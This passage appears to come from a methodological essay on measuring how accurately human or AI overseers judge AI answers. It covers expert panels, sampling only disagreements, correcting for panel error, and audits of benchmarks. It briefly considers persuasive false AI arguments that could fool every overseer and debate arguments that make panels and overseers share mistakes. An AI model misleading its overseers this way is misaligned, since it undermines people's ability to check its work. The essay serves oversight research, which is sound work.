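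The large-sample estimates can be calculated by hand from their settings. In the verified set, 75% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 75%. In the test set, 50% are correct and the judge accepts 60%. The verified labels alone give an estimate of 75% for the test set, Tenenbein's formula gives 66%, PPI gives 60%, and Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%.

The estimates differ because each method puts a different weight λ on the gap between the two cheap averages. The true share is 25 points lower in the test set, but the judge's acceptance rate falls by only 15 points, because its *J* is 0.6. Rogan–Gladen divides the 15 points by 0.6 and recovers all 25. PPI subtracts 15, and Tenenbein's formula, which uses the smallest weight, subtracts 9. That small weight is best in a random sample, where a gap between the cheap averages is mostly noise. Here the gap reflects a real difference, so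 Tenenbein's formula leaves 16 of the 25 points uncorrected.

Rogan–Gladen's advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates in both sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates may differ if the answers differ in length, style or type of prompt. The table shows how much this matters for the panel that declined half of the hard items. It compares an expert who is equally accurate on easy and hard items with one who is right on 90% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. The overseer's true accuracy is 90% in both columns.

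| Method | Expert 80% on both | Expert 90% on easy, 70% on hard |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Tenenbein | 92.3% | 91.6% |
| PPI | 91.1% | 88.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 90.0% | 85.3% |

If the expert's error rates are constant, Rogan–Gladen removes all the bias, even with no record of which items were hard. If the expert makes more errors on the hard items, Rogan–Gladen has the largest error of the four. The second case seems much more likely in practice, since items that are hard for an overseer will often be hard for an expert too. Fiedler's biology questions, discussed earlier, show how much an AI judge's error rates can change from one model's answers to another's.

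The panel's verdicts allow only a partial check of the condition. If the researchers had recorded each item's difficulty, they could compare the expert's agreement with the overseer on easy and hard items that the overseer got right. The 90% and 70% in the second column would be based on 98 and 41 verdicts, enough to notice the difference. But the specificity of the cheap score depends on the overseer's mistakes, and the panel would have found only two among the easy items. Where the error rates differ, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group, and combining the results.

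The Rogan–Gladen method also adds variance, so it is worth using only when the AI judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues compared it with averaging the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B, none of the seven AI judges they tested was accurate enough to make Rogan–Gladen more precise. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

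To reduce the variance, Lee and colleagues recommend choosing how many verified items of each true class to collect. A pilot with, say, ten items of each class gives rough error rates, and a formula then divides the remaining budget between the classes. This works if items with known answers already exist. In an oversight study, the true class is whether the overseer was right, which nobody knows until the panel has ruled. For World A, the formula gives about 148 items that the overseer got right and 52 that it got wrong. Finding 52 mistakes by an overseer that is right 90% of the time would take about 520 panel verdicts, which is already a larger random sample than the planned 200.

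### Drawing and keeping the sample

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. The researchers should first finalize the list of 1,000 items and number each one. A program can then draw the 200 using a *random seed*, a starting number that makes the program produce the same list every time. If the researchers record the seed and the program, anyone can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody edited it.

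Researchers should choose the seed once and save the resulting list before anyone looks at how the overseer did on the selected items. Otherwise, someone could try several seeds and keep the draw that makes the overseer look best. If the list has too many or too few disputed items, researchers have no reason to draw again, because the group weights correct for the imbalance. If they want an exact balance, they can draw separately from agreed and disputed items. In a multiwave design, before the first verdicts arrive, they should write down the rule for choosing each later batch.

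An item stays on the list even if it turns out to be long, ambiguous or outside the panel's field. Replacing it with an easier one brings the sample back to 200 but has the same effect as letting the panel decline it. The panel should have a "cannot decide" option, with space for a reason, so that the researchers can see which items cause trouble. It should also work through the list in random order, so that if the money runs out after 150 verdicts, those 150 are still a random sample. They wouldn't be if the panel had left the hardest items until last. The panelists should not see the earlier verdicts, for reasons a later section covers.

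Naaktgeboren and colleagues advise researchers to predict which verdicts will be missing and to plan the analysis before the study begins. For an oversight study, that means recording likely causes of difficulty, such as an answer's length and subject and the expert's confidence, for all 1,000 items, not just the 200. The final report should give the number of items drawn, judged, declined and lost, separately for agreed and disputed items, so that readers can work out the best and worst cases.

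## Comparing two overseers with one set of panel verdicts

Most oversight experiments test whether one way of judging items works better than another, for example whether people judge better after reading a debate between two AI models than unaided. To compare two overseers, researchers need panel verdicts only on the items where those two disagree. This differs from estimating a single overseer's accuracy, which comes out too high if the panel checks only the items where the overseer and an expert disagree, as the last section showed.

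Suppose a debate overseer and an unaided overseer each give a yes-or-no verdict on the same 1,000 items, and they agree on 880. On each of those 880, both are right or both are wrong, so the item doesn't affect the difference between their scores. On each of the other 120, exactly one of them is right. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, traces this observation to a 1947 paper by McNemar, and the corresponding test is still named after him.

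### Sixty verdicts on 120 disagreements

The panel judges a random 60 of the 120 disagreements. It sides with the debate overseer on 40 and with the unaided overseer on 20. The estimated difference in accuracy is

0.12 × (40 − 20)/60 = 0.04,

or four percentage points in favor of debate. To find the standard error, score each verdict +1 if it favors the debate overseer and −1 if it favors the other. The scores have a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 1 − 1/9 = 8/9, so the standard error is

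0.12 × √((8/9)/60) ≈ 0.015.

The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about one to seven percentage points. If the two overseers were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur 1.3% of the time.

If 60 verdicts were spread over all 1,000 items, only about seven would fall on items where the overseers disagree, and the standard error would be about 0.042. The researchers would need about 500 verdicts spread this way to match the precision of 60 verdicts on disagreements alone.

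Balachandran proved that this saving is general. The paper studies a team checking whether an updated model is worse than the old one by more than some tolerance. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the disagreement rate if the team labels only items on which the two models disagree, but in proportion to the rate if it can't see where they disagree. In replayed tests on real updates, labelling only disagreements took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything.

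The disagreement rate also limits how much two overseers can differ in accuracy, even before the panel has judged anything. If they disagree on 12% of items, their accuracies can't differ by more than 12 points. Balachandran's procedure used this limit to clear 56% of harmless updates without any labels. This will rarely work for oversight protocols, because switching protocols should change far more verdicts than a routine software update does.

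The 60 items still have to be a random sample of the disagreements, but more elaborate sampling seems to add little. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer) derives the sampling rates that give the best chance of detecting a difference between two models. The method needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than ordinary random sampling, but for classifiers it was only marginally better than drawing uniformly from the disagreements.

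The single-expert labels can also help here, because on each disagreement the expert's label agrees with one overseer or the other. If the expert is right on 80% of the disagreements, whichever overseer is right, using the labels alone would shrink the estimated gap from four points to 2.4. Applying Tenenbein's estimator to the 120 disagreements removes that bias and gives a variance one-sixth lower than using the panel's 60 verdicts alone. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because items on which two overseers disagree are likely to be hard for the expert too.

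### What the disagreements leave out

Scaled up to all 120 disagreements, the panel's verdicts imply that the debate overseer is right on 80 and the unaided overseer on 40. Their accuracies would be 96% and 92% if both were right on all 880 agreed items, or 8% and 4% if both were wrong on all of them. The verdicts fit either case equally well, so they give no information about the errors the two overseers share.

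That matters when deciding whether debate is worth using. Raising accuracy from 92% to 96% halves the number of mistakes, but an overseer that improves from 52% to 56% is still wrong 44% of the time.

Resolving two tests' disagreements with a perfect standard shows which test has the higher overall accuracy and by how much. The FDA's 2003 draft guidance was too pessimistic in stating that this method shows only which test is right more often. In the agency's 220-patient example from the last section, the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements and the old test in one, so the new test was right on seven more patients, or 3.2% of the total.

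Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, tried to estimate a new model's absolute performance by assuming that the old model's was already known. They compared two versions of a neural network that checks heart recordings for an irregular rhythm. The versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts reviewed only those. Adding the observed improvement to the old version's earlier specificity of 72.7% gave 87.5% for the new one.

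The team then had experts label all 1,372 recordings in a second dataset, from different patients. The new model's specificity was 88.9%, close to the estimate. But the old model's specificity was 81.4% instead of 72.7%, and the improvement was 7.5 points instead of 14.8. These two differences nearly cancelled out, so the close match only weakly supports borrowing a baseline.

A better solution is to combine the comparison with the usual random subsample. If the panel has already judged 200 of the 1,000 items at random, about 24 of those are disagreements. The researchers can then draw another 36 at random from the remaining 96 disagreements. With 236 verdicts, they can estimate both overseers' absolute accuracies and still have the same 60 disagreements for the comparison. They have to weight agreed and disagreed items separately, because the panel has seen half of the disagreements but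 only a fifth of the agreements.

### Screening tests

Medical researchers often have to compare two screening tests when they can't give everyone the reference procedure. For example, few people would accept a biopsy after two negative results. In 1987, Schatzkin and colleagues showed that verifying only the people who test positive on at least one test is enough to estimate the ratio of the two tests' sensitivities (recounted in van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021, *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*). The same holds for the ratio of their false-positive rates.

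An oversight study could use this design to look for rare flaws. Suppose the two overseers check 1,000 answers and the panel reviews every answer that either of them flags.

| Flagged by | Answers | Real flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both overseers | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Only the debate overseer | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Only the unaided overseer | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The debate overseer finds 40 real flaws and the unaided overseer finds 32, so the debate overseer is 1.25 times as sensitive. This ratio doesn't depend on how many flaws both missed. If there are 50 flaws in total, the sensitivities are 80% and 64%, and if there are 100, they are 40% and 32%. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997) note in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* that this design can't give unbiased absolute rates.

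If the panel reviewed only the 50 disagreements, the researchers would still learn that the debate overseer finds eight more flaws and raises two more false alarms. They wouldn't learn the ratio of 1.25, which also depends on the 28 flaws that both overseers found.

Some studies report absolute rates anyway. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* compared three tests and verified only patients who were positive on at least one. Its researchers argued that they could treat the missed cases as negligible because hardly anyone negative on all three tests would have the disease. That assumption is riskier for overseers, because one persuasive false argument might fool all of them.

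Verifying a random share of the all-negative cases would test the assumption, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* recommends doing so. Its prostate-cancer data show why. Of the 166 men who had a biopsy, only one had been negative on all three screening tests, and he had it because separate software had detected a lesion. Another 220 men with three negative results had no biopsy.

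### When the overseers see different items

Two protocols can't always use the same items, because someone who has judged an item unaided can't easily forget it before judging it again with help. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read the same mammograms without AI support and then, six weeks later, with it. The gap reduces the effect of memory, but anything else that changed in the meantime gets mixed up with the effect of the AI. Alternatively, different people can judge the same items under each protocol, but differences between the people then add disagreements unrelated to the protocols.

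If each overseer judges a separate set of items, the variances of the two accuracy estimates add up. With accuracies of 90% and 86% and 30 panel verdicts for each overseer, the standard error of the difference is 8.4 points instead of 1.5. Reaching 1.5 points would take about 1,870 verdicts in total.

The two sets of items must also be equally difficult. Random assignment ensures this only if the overseers complete the items they are assigned. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* (Alonzo and Kittelson, 2006) proposed a compromise in which each person first takes one of two tests, chosen at random. Only those who test positive then take the other test and the reference procedure. In an oversight study, this design would avoid paying for both overseers on every item.

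Van de Ven and colleagues show that the original estimator for this design can fail when people drop out. In a cervical-screening trial, more women withdrew if their first test required a visit to a health-care provider than if they could collect the sample themselves. If the women who withdrew were at higher risk, the two groups no longer had the same share of cases. The same problem could arise in an oversight study if unaided participants skipped the hardest items.

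Their alternative uses only cases that the first test found. It divides the share of test B's cases that test A also finds by the share of test A's cases that test B also finds. In the flaw-finding example, the debate overseer finds 28 of the unaided overseer's 32 flaws, or 87.5%, and the unaided overseer finds 28 of the debate overseer's 40, or 70%. The ratio is again 1.25. The method works even if the two groups have different numbers of flaws, but it assumes that each overseer's sensitivity is the same in both.

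### More than two options, and other scores

On multiple-choice questions, two overseers can disagree and both be wrong. Such an item adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy, but nobody can identify it until the panel has judged it. Suppose the panel sides with the debate overseer on 33 of the 60 disagreements, with the unaided overseer on 13, and with neither on 14. The estimate is still 0.12 × (33 − 13)/60 = 0.04. The standard error falls slightly, to 0.013, because the 14 zeros are closer to the mean than the wins and losses are.

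Agreed items cancel only if each item's score depends solely on the verdict and the truth about that item. *F1*, a common measure that combines the share of true yeses a judge finds with the share of its yeses that are correct, doesn't meet this condition. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items, four of which are truly yes. Two classifiers both say yes to three items and no to four. On the other three items, the first classifier says yes and the second says no, and only one of these items is truly yes.

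Labelling the items on which the two classifiers disagree is enough to rank them by accuracy, but not by F1. The classifier that says no on those items is right on one more of them, so its accuracy is ten percentage points higher wherever the other three true yeses are. If those three are all among the shared noes, its F1 is 0 and the other classifier's is 0.2. If they are all among the shared yeses, its F1 is 0.86 and the other's is 0.8.

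Confidence ratings cause a similar problem, because two overseers who give the same wrong verdict can still differ in how sure they were. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared classifiers by accuracy and by a score that weights errors by the classifier's confidence. Across 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labels on the items where the classifiers disagreed settled every choice based on accuracy and none based on the weighted score.

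### Several protocols sharing one subsample

Comparing three overseers takes fewer panel verdicts together than in a separate study for each pair. When overseers answer yes or no, any item on which the three don't all agree splits them two to one, so two of the three pairs disagree on it. If each pair disagrees on 120 items, there are 180 such items in total. Panel verdicts on a random 90 of them cover about 60 disagreements for each pair, whereas three separate studies would need 180 verdicts to do the same.

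With four or more overseers, some items separate more pairs of overseers than others. Sawade and colleagues suggest finding the best sampling rates for each pair and averaging them across pairs. If every pair among four overseers disagrees equally often, an item that splits them two against two would be a third more likely to reach the panel than one that splits them three against one, because it separates four pairs instead of three.

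Comparisons that share verdicts aren't independent, and running several increases the chance of a false finding. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For three comparisons with an overall error rate of 5%, each needs a p-value below about 1.7%. The 40–20 split narrowly meets that threshold.

Researchers who only want to find the best protocol can stop paying for comparisons among the weaker ones. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) presents a method for choosing among many models. On one language dataset, it needed 72% to 75% fewer labels than the best competing method to find a model within one percentage point or less of the top accuracy.

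### Repeated rounds

Researchers may also want to know whether one overseer has improved since last year. Swensen studied this problem for the Norwegian labour statistics described earlier. The estimated change is the difference between two of Tenenbein's estimates, and its variance is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance depends on how many people take part in the survey both times.

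Suppose the cheap scores are unlimited, each round verifies *m* units, and a fraction *r* of those units are the same in both rounds. If *p* and *K* also stay the same, the variance of the estimated change is

2[*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *K*) − *rC*]/*m*,

where *C* is the covariance between the rounds of whatever part of the true score the cheap score doesn't predict. With no cheap scores, *K* is zero and *C* is the covariance of the true scores themselves.

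Swensen constructed three cases in which 55% of people truly belong to the labour force in both rounds and 4% change status between them. The cheap measure matches the truth for 82%, 86% and 94% of people in the three cases. The table gives the variance of the estimated change as a percentage of its value with no cheap scores and no overlap. The rows for full overlap follow from Swensen's formulas, and the others are Swensen's figures.

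| | Case 1, *K* = 0.40 | Case 2, *K* = 0.51 | Case 3, *K* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate measure alone, no overlap | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accurate measure alone, half overlap | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Accurate measure alone, full overlap | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Combined estimate, no overlap | 60 | 49 | 23 |
| Combined estimate, half overlap | 44 | 34 | 21 |
| Combined estimate, full overlap | 26 | 18 | 17 |

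Re-verifying half of the units cuts the variance by 45 points without cheap scores, but with them by 16 points in the first case, 15 in the second and only two in the third. Swensen tentatively concludes that re-verifying the same units matters less as the cheap scores improve, because the accurate measurements matter less.

With full overlap, however, using the cheap scores makes the estimate noisier. In the first case, the cheap score changes for 22% of people, although only 4% change their true status. Correcting each round separately adds noise from these score changes, which a direct comparison of the same people avoids. Swensen notes that following each person through both rounds would allow a more efficient estimator, but doesn't derive it.

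Full overlap costs less in oversight research than in a labour survey. The survey has to interview people again because their employment may change, but the correct verdict on an item normally stays the same. Researchers can therefore use last year's panel verdicts to score this year's overseer on the same items, and should collect any new verdicts on items where the overseer's verdict has changed. If the overseer may have seen the old items or their answers in the meantime, the researchers need new items, which leaves no overlap and makes the single-expert labels most useful.

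## When the panel itself makes mistakes

So far we have treated the panel's verdicts as correct. If the panel is sometimes wrong, double sampling measures how often the overseer agrees with the panel, so the 90.1% for our 1,000 items estimates agreement rather than accuracy.

Suppose an overseer is right on 90% of items and the panel is wrong on 5%, with independent errors. The first section's formula then gives the overseer an apparent accuracy of 86%. Even a flawless overseer would score only 95%. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* describes the same problem in medicine, where a little uncertainty in the reference diagnosis can make it nearly impossible for a perfect test to meet a required sensitivity of 99%.

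Write ε for the panel's error rate and *s* for the share of items that the panel and the overseer both get wrong. Then

agreement = accuracy − ε + 2*s*.

Since *s* is between 0 and ε, the score is always within ε of the true accuracy. Here it must lie between 85% and 95%. As with the single expert's labels, the score is too high if the overseer repeats more than half of the panel's mistakes. Mistakes that the panel shares with the single expert make the cheap labels look more accurate than they are but don't inflate the overseer's score.

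Judging more items doesn't correct this bias. It reduces the standard error from about 2.4 points with 200 panel verdicts to 0.35 with 10,000, so the larger study would produce a narrow interval around 86% that excludes the true 90%.

Shared errors can also distort a comparison between two overseers. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests only if one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. An experiment on debate could easily meet that condition. Suppose a debate overseer and an unaided overseer are both right 90% of the time, and the panel reads the same AI arguments as the debate overseer. If those arguments lead the debate overseer to repeat four-fifths of the panel's mistakes, its measured accuracy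 is 93%. The unaided overseer's errors are independent of the panel's, and its measured accuracy is 86%, so debate appears seven points better even though the two overseers are equally accurate.

Panel errors do even more damage when the flaw is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers contain a serious flaw, and the panel's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The panel flags 19 of the flawed answers and 49 of the 980 sound ones. An overseer that catches 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers would flag only about 20 of the 68 answers the panel flagged, so its sensitivity would appear to be 29%.

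### Audits of expert-written benchmarks

Audits of AI benchmarks, whose answer keys come from experts, give a partial idea of how large ε might be. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 of the very difficult questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using outside specialists, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by their own experts. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions covered badly worded questions and faulty worked solutions as well as wrong answers, so the share of wrong answers is lower than one might infer from these numbers. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong.

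*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., September 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of the same exam. Three other recent audits cover knowledge of bioengineering (*BioEVAL*, 2026), questions about videos of online tutoring (*VIRA-Bench*, 2026), and questions about what a fictional character would do in a given situation (*HEART-Bench*, 2026).

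| Benchmark | Items the experts audited | Items they found flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | the 98 of 202 that a leading model kept failing | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | all 50 | 30 |
| CritPt (advanced physics) | 56 of 70, limited by available expertise | 21 |
| *BioEVAL* | the 20 that fewest models got right and 20 that all got right | 21 |
| *VIRA-Bench* | 300 drawn at random within strata, plus 60 high-risk items | 20 |
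| *HEART-Bench* | 176, two from each of 88 strata | 0 |

Much of the variation comes from how the auditors chose the items. The 86 flawed physics questions are 43% of all 202, but the audit skipped the 104 that the model had apparently answered correctly. It would therefore have missed any mistake that the model and the answer key shared, just as discrepant analysis misses errors that two tests share. The *BioEVAL* audit looked only at extremes, so we can infer little from its rate about the other 340 questions. *VIRA-Bench* comes closest to a random audit, but its 5.6% includes the high-risk items and was measured after a round of automatic filtering.

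Two physicists reviewed each of 196 questions for Ansari and colleagues and decided whether the benchmark, the automatic grader or the model was at fault. They disagreed on 56 questions (28.6%). At least one reviewer must be wrong in each disagreement, so reviewers were wrong at least 14% of the time on average, though these questions were unusually contentious. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an expert guided by statistical warning signs found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed.

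Experts also err on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives specialists' accuracy as 65%, or 74% after leaving out errors they identified in retrospect. The widely used Diamond subset keeps 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Selecting for agreement should remove many bad questions, but not those on which the experts agree on a wrong answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ran a statistical check on 165 of the Diamond questions and flagged six where stronger models favored an answer other than the official one. Some or all of the six official answers may be right, because GPQA's wrong options are meant to be tempting.

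For an oversight study on difficult material, then, a panel error rate of 5% may be optimistic.

### Expert panels in medicine

Medical researchers often rely on a panel when no error-free test exists, but they have rarely measured how well it works. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 such studies. Three-quarters of the panels had three or fewer members, 83% of the studies left out at least one critical detail of the panel's procedure, and only 21% measured whether the panel's decisions were reproducible. An update, *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), covered 318 later studies. In about a fifth of them, it was still unclear how the panel had reached its decisions.

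The best evidence on what makes a panel accurate comes from simulation. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated experts who used four imperfect tests to estimate each patient's chance of having a disease, and a threshold turned their combined estimate into a yes-or-no verdict. The study then used these verdicts to evaluate a new test whose true sensitivity was 80%. The new test's estimated sensitivity ranged from 60.1% to 77.4% across scenarios when the experts' four tests were each 80% accurate, and from 48.5% to 73.4% when they were each 70% accurate.

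In the simulation, panels of two, three and ten experts had the same average error, and so did studies of 100 and 1,000 patients. That result follows partly from the simulation's design, because all the experts worked from the same test results. But panelists in an oversight study may be limited in the same way if they all read one AI answer and can't check it independently. Letting them run the code or look up the original sources would probably help more than adding a fourth panelist.

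Some studies replace the panel's judgment with a fixed rule for combining several tests, called a *composite reference standard*. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) analyses the common rule that a patient has the disease if any one test is positive. Each added test catches more true cases but also adds false alarms, unless it never gives any. The equivalent for a panel is to reject an answer if any member objects. Suppose each of three members catches 80% of flawed answers and accepts 95% of sound ones, with independent errors. This rule catches 99% of the flawed answers but also rejects 14% of the sound ones. A majority vote catches 90% of the flawed answers and rejects fewer than 1% of the sound ones.

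*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* adds that results from these standards vary with how common the disease is, so results from different studies may not be comparable. Schiller and colleagues also found that a new test can look too accurate if its errors depend on those of the composite standard.

### Running the panel

**Independent first votes.** If three panelists are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict will be wrong on 2.8% of items. If half of each panelist's errors instead come from misleading items that fool everyone, the majority will be wrong on 5.8%, and adding two more panelists will lower this only to 5.1%. Discussion before the vote can create shared errors, because one confident member may persuade the rest. It can also correct mistakes, and Bertens and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether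 groups decide better than individuals.

A reasonable compromise is for the panelists to vote privately and then discuss the items they disagree on. Only 11% of the studies in the 2025 review did this. The private votes also show how often the panelists disagree, and the average error rate of any two panelists is at least half the rate at which they disagree. The panel should also discuss a random sample of the unanimous items, since some unanimous verdicts will be wrong.

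**Blinding.** A panel that sees the overseer's verdict may defer to it, a problem known in medicine as *incorporation bias*. In our example, the panel rejected the overseer's verdict on 22 of 200 items. If seeing the verdicts had led it to drop a fifth of those objections, the panel's average would have risen from 89% to about 91%. Seeing the expert's labels could instead lower the average. The panel sided with the overseer against the expert on 42 items, and if it had switched to the expert's label on a fifth of those, the average would have fallen to about 85%.

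In 18% of the studies in the 2025 review, the panel saw the new test's result. The usual justification is that a panel should have all relevant evidence, and withholding some may make its verdicts worse. The review still recommends withholding the result as the cautious choice. Bertens and colleagues describe *staged unblinding*, in which the panel decides once without the result and again after seeing it. An oversight study could do this with the AI's arguments and report both scores. A large difference would show that the arguments changed the panel's verdicts, but not whether they informed or misled the panel.

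The person who settles disagreements can also be kept from seeing where each verdict came from. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of reasoning errors by AI models, the lead author combined labels from physicists and from a debate between language models without seeing the source of each label. This adjudication decided 42 of the 237 labels overall, but 16 of the 24 in the category of most interest, correct answers with faulty reasoning. In the *HEART-Bench* audit, three experts who couldn't see the answer key all chose its answer on 89.2% of items. A fourth expert, who could see the key, upheld it on all 19 remaining items. Two of the three blind experts had already chosen the key's answer on each of those, so the fourth may well have been right, but the result would have been more convincing if the fourth had been blind too.

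An odd number of panelists always produces a majority on a yes-or-no question, but a narrow majority may carry little information. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists decided whether patients needed a referral for diabetic eye disease. They split two to one on 26 of 335 patients, and an AI system agreed with the majority on 12 of those and disagreed on 14. Researchers should decide in advance how to handle split votes. The *BioEVAL* audit, for example, had a preset rule that sent a question back for revision if fewer than two-thirds of the votes favored keeping it. Researchers should also report the overseer's score separately for unanimous and split items.

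Some items have no correct verdict, and an "undecidable" option lets the panel say so. One physics question in the audit by Ansari and colleagues asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing data, yet its answer key listed 33 nanoseconds. Zhai and colleagues left 28% of Humanity's Last Exam undecided, partly because of unresolved disagreement among experts. *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019) found in simulations that making an uncertain panel answer yes or no biases the accuracy estimate, in a direction that depends on the circumstances.

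The 2025 review advises against dropping the undecided items, because dropping them would inflate the score, just as missing verdicts on hard items do. If an item has an answer that the panel couldn't find, it belongs in the best-case and worst-case bounds for missing verdicts. If the question is defective, accuracy has no meaning for that item, and researchers should report the number of such items separately.

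Letting panelists give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts solves only part of the problem. Suppose the panel gives each of 100 answers a 70% chance of being correct, and 70 of them are. An overseer that accepts all 100 is right 70% of the time. If the panel has to give yes-or-no verdicts, it says yes to every answer and the overseer scores 100%. If the overseer instead gets 0.7 points for each answer it accepts, it scores 70%, which is accurate. But a flawless overseer, which accepts the 70 correct answers and rejects the other 30, would score 70% with yes-or-no verdicts and only 58% with probabilities (70 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.3 = 58 points). Probabilities therefore work if the overseer has no information about these answers that the panel lacks, but this assumption fails for the highly capable overseers that researchers most want to evaluate.

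### Reporting agreement, or a range for accuracy

The simplest response to panel error is to call the result "agreement with the panel". This requires no assumption about the panel's accuracy, and may be enough for a hospital or company that wants an overseer to reproduce its own experts' decisions. But agreement doesn't measure whether the overseer is correct, and scores from different panels may not be comparable. Readers need to know who was on the panel, what they saw and how they decided. *The LEADING guideline* sets reporting standards for such expert assessments.

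If researchers can put an upper limit on the panel's error rate, they can report a range for true accuracy. The table applies the formula above to the estimated agreement of 90.1%.

| Panel's error rate | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy with any pattern of shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9% | 89.1% to 91.1% |
| 2% | 91.8% | 88.1% to 92.1% |
| 5% | 94.6% | 85.1% to 95.1% |
| 8% | 97.7% | 82.1% to 98.1% |

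Adding sampling error to both ends widens these ranges, to about 81% to 99% when the panel error rate is 5%. The range holds only if the panel's true error rate is within the assumed limit, and the audits show how easily researchers could set that limit too low. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) lists a similar method by Emerson and colleagues that gives upper and lower bounds for a test's sensitivity and specificity when the accuracy of the reference is known.

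### Judging the panel's cases again

A second panel can check a random part of the first panel's work. Suppose it judges 50 of the 200 items and disagrees with the first panel on five. The two panels' average error rate on those 50 must be at least 5%, whatever pattern their errors follow. If both panels have the same error rate ε and err independently, they disagree on a share 2ε(1 − ε) of items, which puts ε at 5.3%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, ε is higher, but comparing their verdicts won't reveal this. The estimate is also rough, because five disagreements in 50 are compatible with a long-run disagreement rate from 3% to 22%.

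*Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, checked its panel verdicts by having two three-person panels judge the same 20 patients. Asking one panel to judge some items again is easier, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a panel can repeat its mistakes. *Evaluating the performance of a video expert panel in assessing respiratory rate*, which studied a panel that measured children's breathing rates from recordings, therefore compared the panel with outside pediatricians as well as checking repeat readings.

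If the second panel has more time or better evidence, the researchers can treat its verdicts as the truth and use them to correct the first panel's results, as in the three-level version of Tenenbein's method. This still assumes a perfect judge, which is now the second panel. The correction is also imprecise. If the second panel overturned three of 50 verdicts, the correction would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the original estimate.

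### Replacing the panel with repeated labels

Other methods use no panel. In *reclassification sampling*, as Bekmetjev and colleagues describe it, every item gets one cheap label and a random share of items get a second label of the same kind. In World A, two experts who are each right 80% of the time and err independently disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of items. Researchers who observe this disagreement rate can work backwards to the experts' 80% accuracy. The overseer agrees with the first expert on 74% of items, and the formula from the first section then gives an overseer accuracy of 90%.

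This calculation needs two assumptions. The first is that repeated labels have independent errors. If the two experts are both wrong on the same 8% of items, instead of the 4% expected under independence, they disagree on only 24% of items. The method then estimates the experts' accuracy at 86% and the overseer's at 83%. If one expert labels everything twice and repeats every mistake, the method estimates the expert's accuracy at 100% and leaves the overseer's at the uncorrected 74%.

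The second assumption is a known ratio between the cheap score's specificity and its sensitivity, which the simplest version sets to one. In an oversight study, a ratio of one means the expert is equally accurate on items the overseer gets right and items it gets wrong, so the overseer's and the expert's errors must be independent too. Bekmetjev and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong ratio, and in the worst case the method estimated the share of true cases at 52.6% when it was 40%. A third independent label removes the need for a known ratio, as in the three-judge method described earlier.

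If the assumptions hold, the savings from reclassification sampling can be large. Bekmetjev and colleagues calculated standard errors for a classifier that is 80% accurate when 10% of items have the property of interest, which matches World A if the property is an overseer mistake. They compared reclassification sampling with two alternatives on the same budget: double sampling and an expensive verdict on every item. The better alternative had a standard error 1.7 times that of reclassification sampling at a cost ratio of 25, and 3.3 times at a ratio of 100. At a ratio of 5, an expensive verdict on every item was better than reclassification sampling.

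Egami and Shin proposed a more flexible method in August 2026. It lets each measurement's error rate vary with an item's observed features, such as a text's length, its estimated difficulty, or its *embedding* (a list of numbers that represents its content). The method uses at least three imperfect measurements of each item and assumes that their errors are independent among items with the same true label and observed features.

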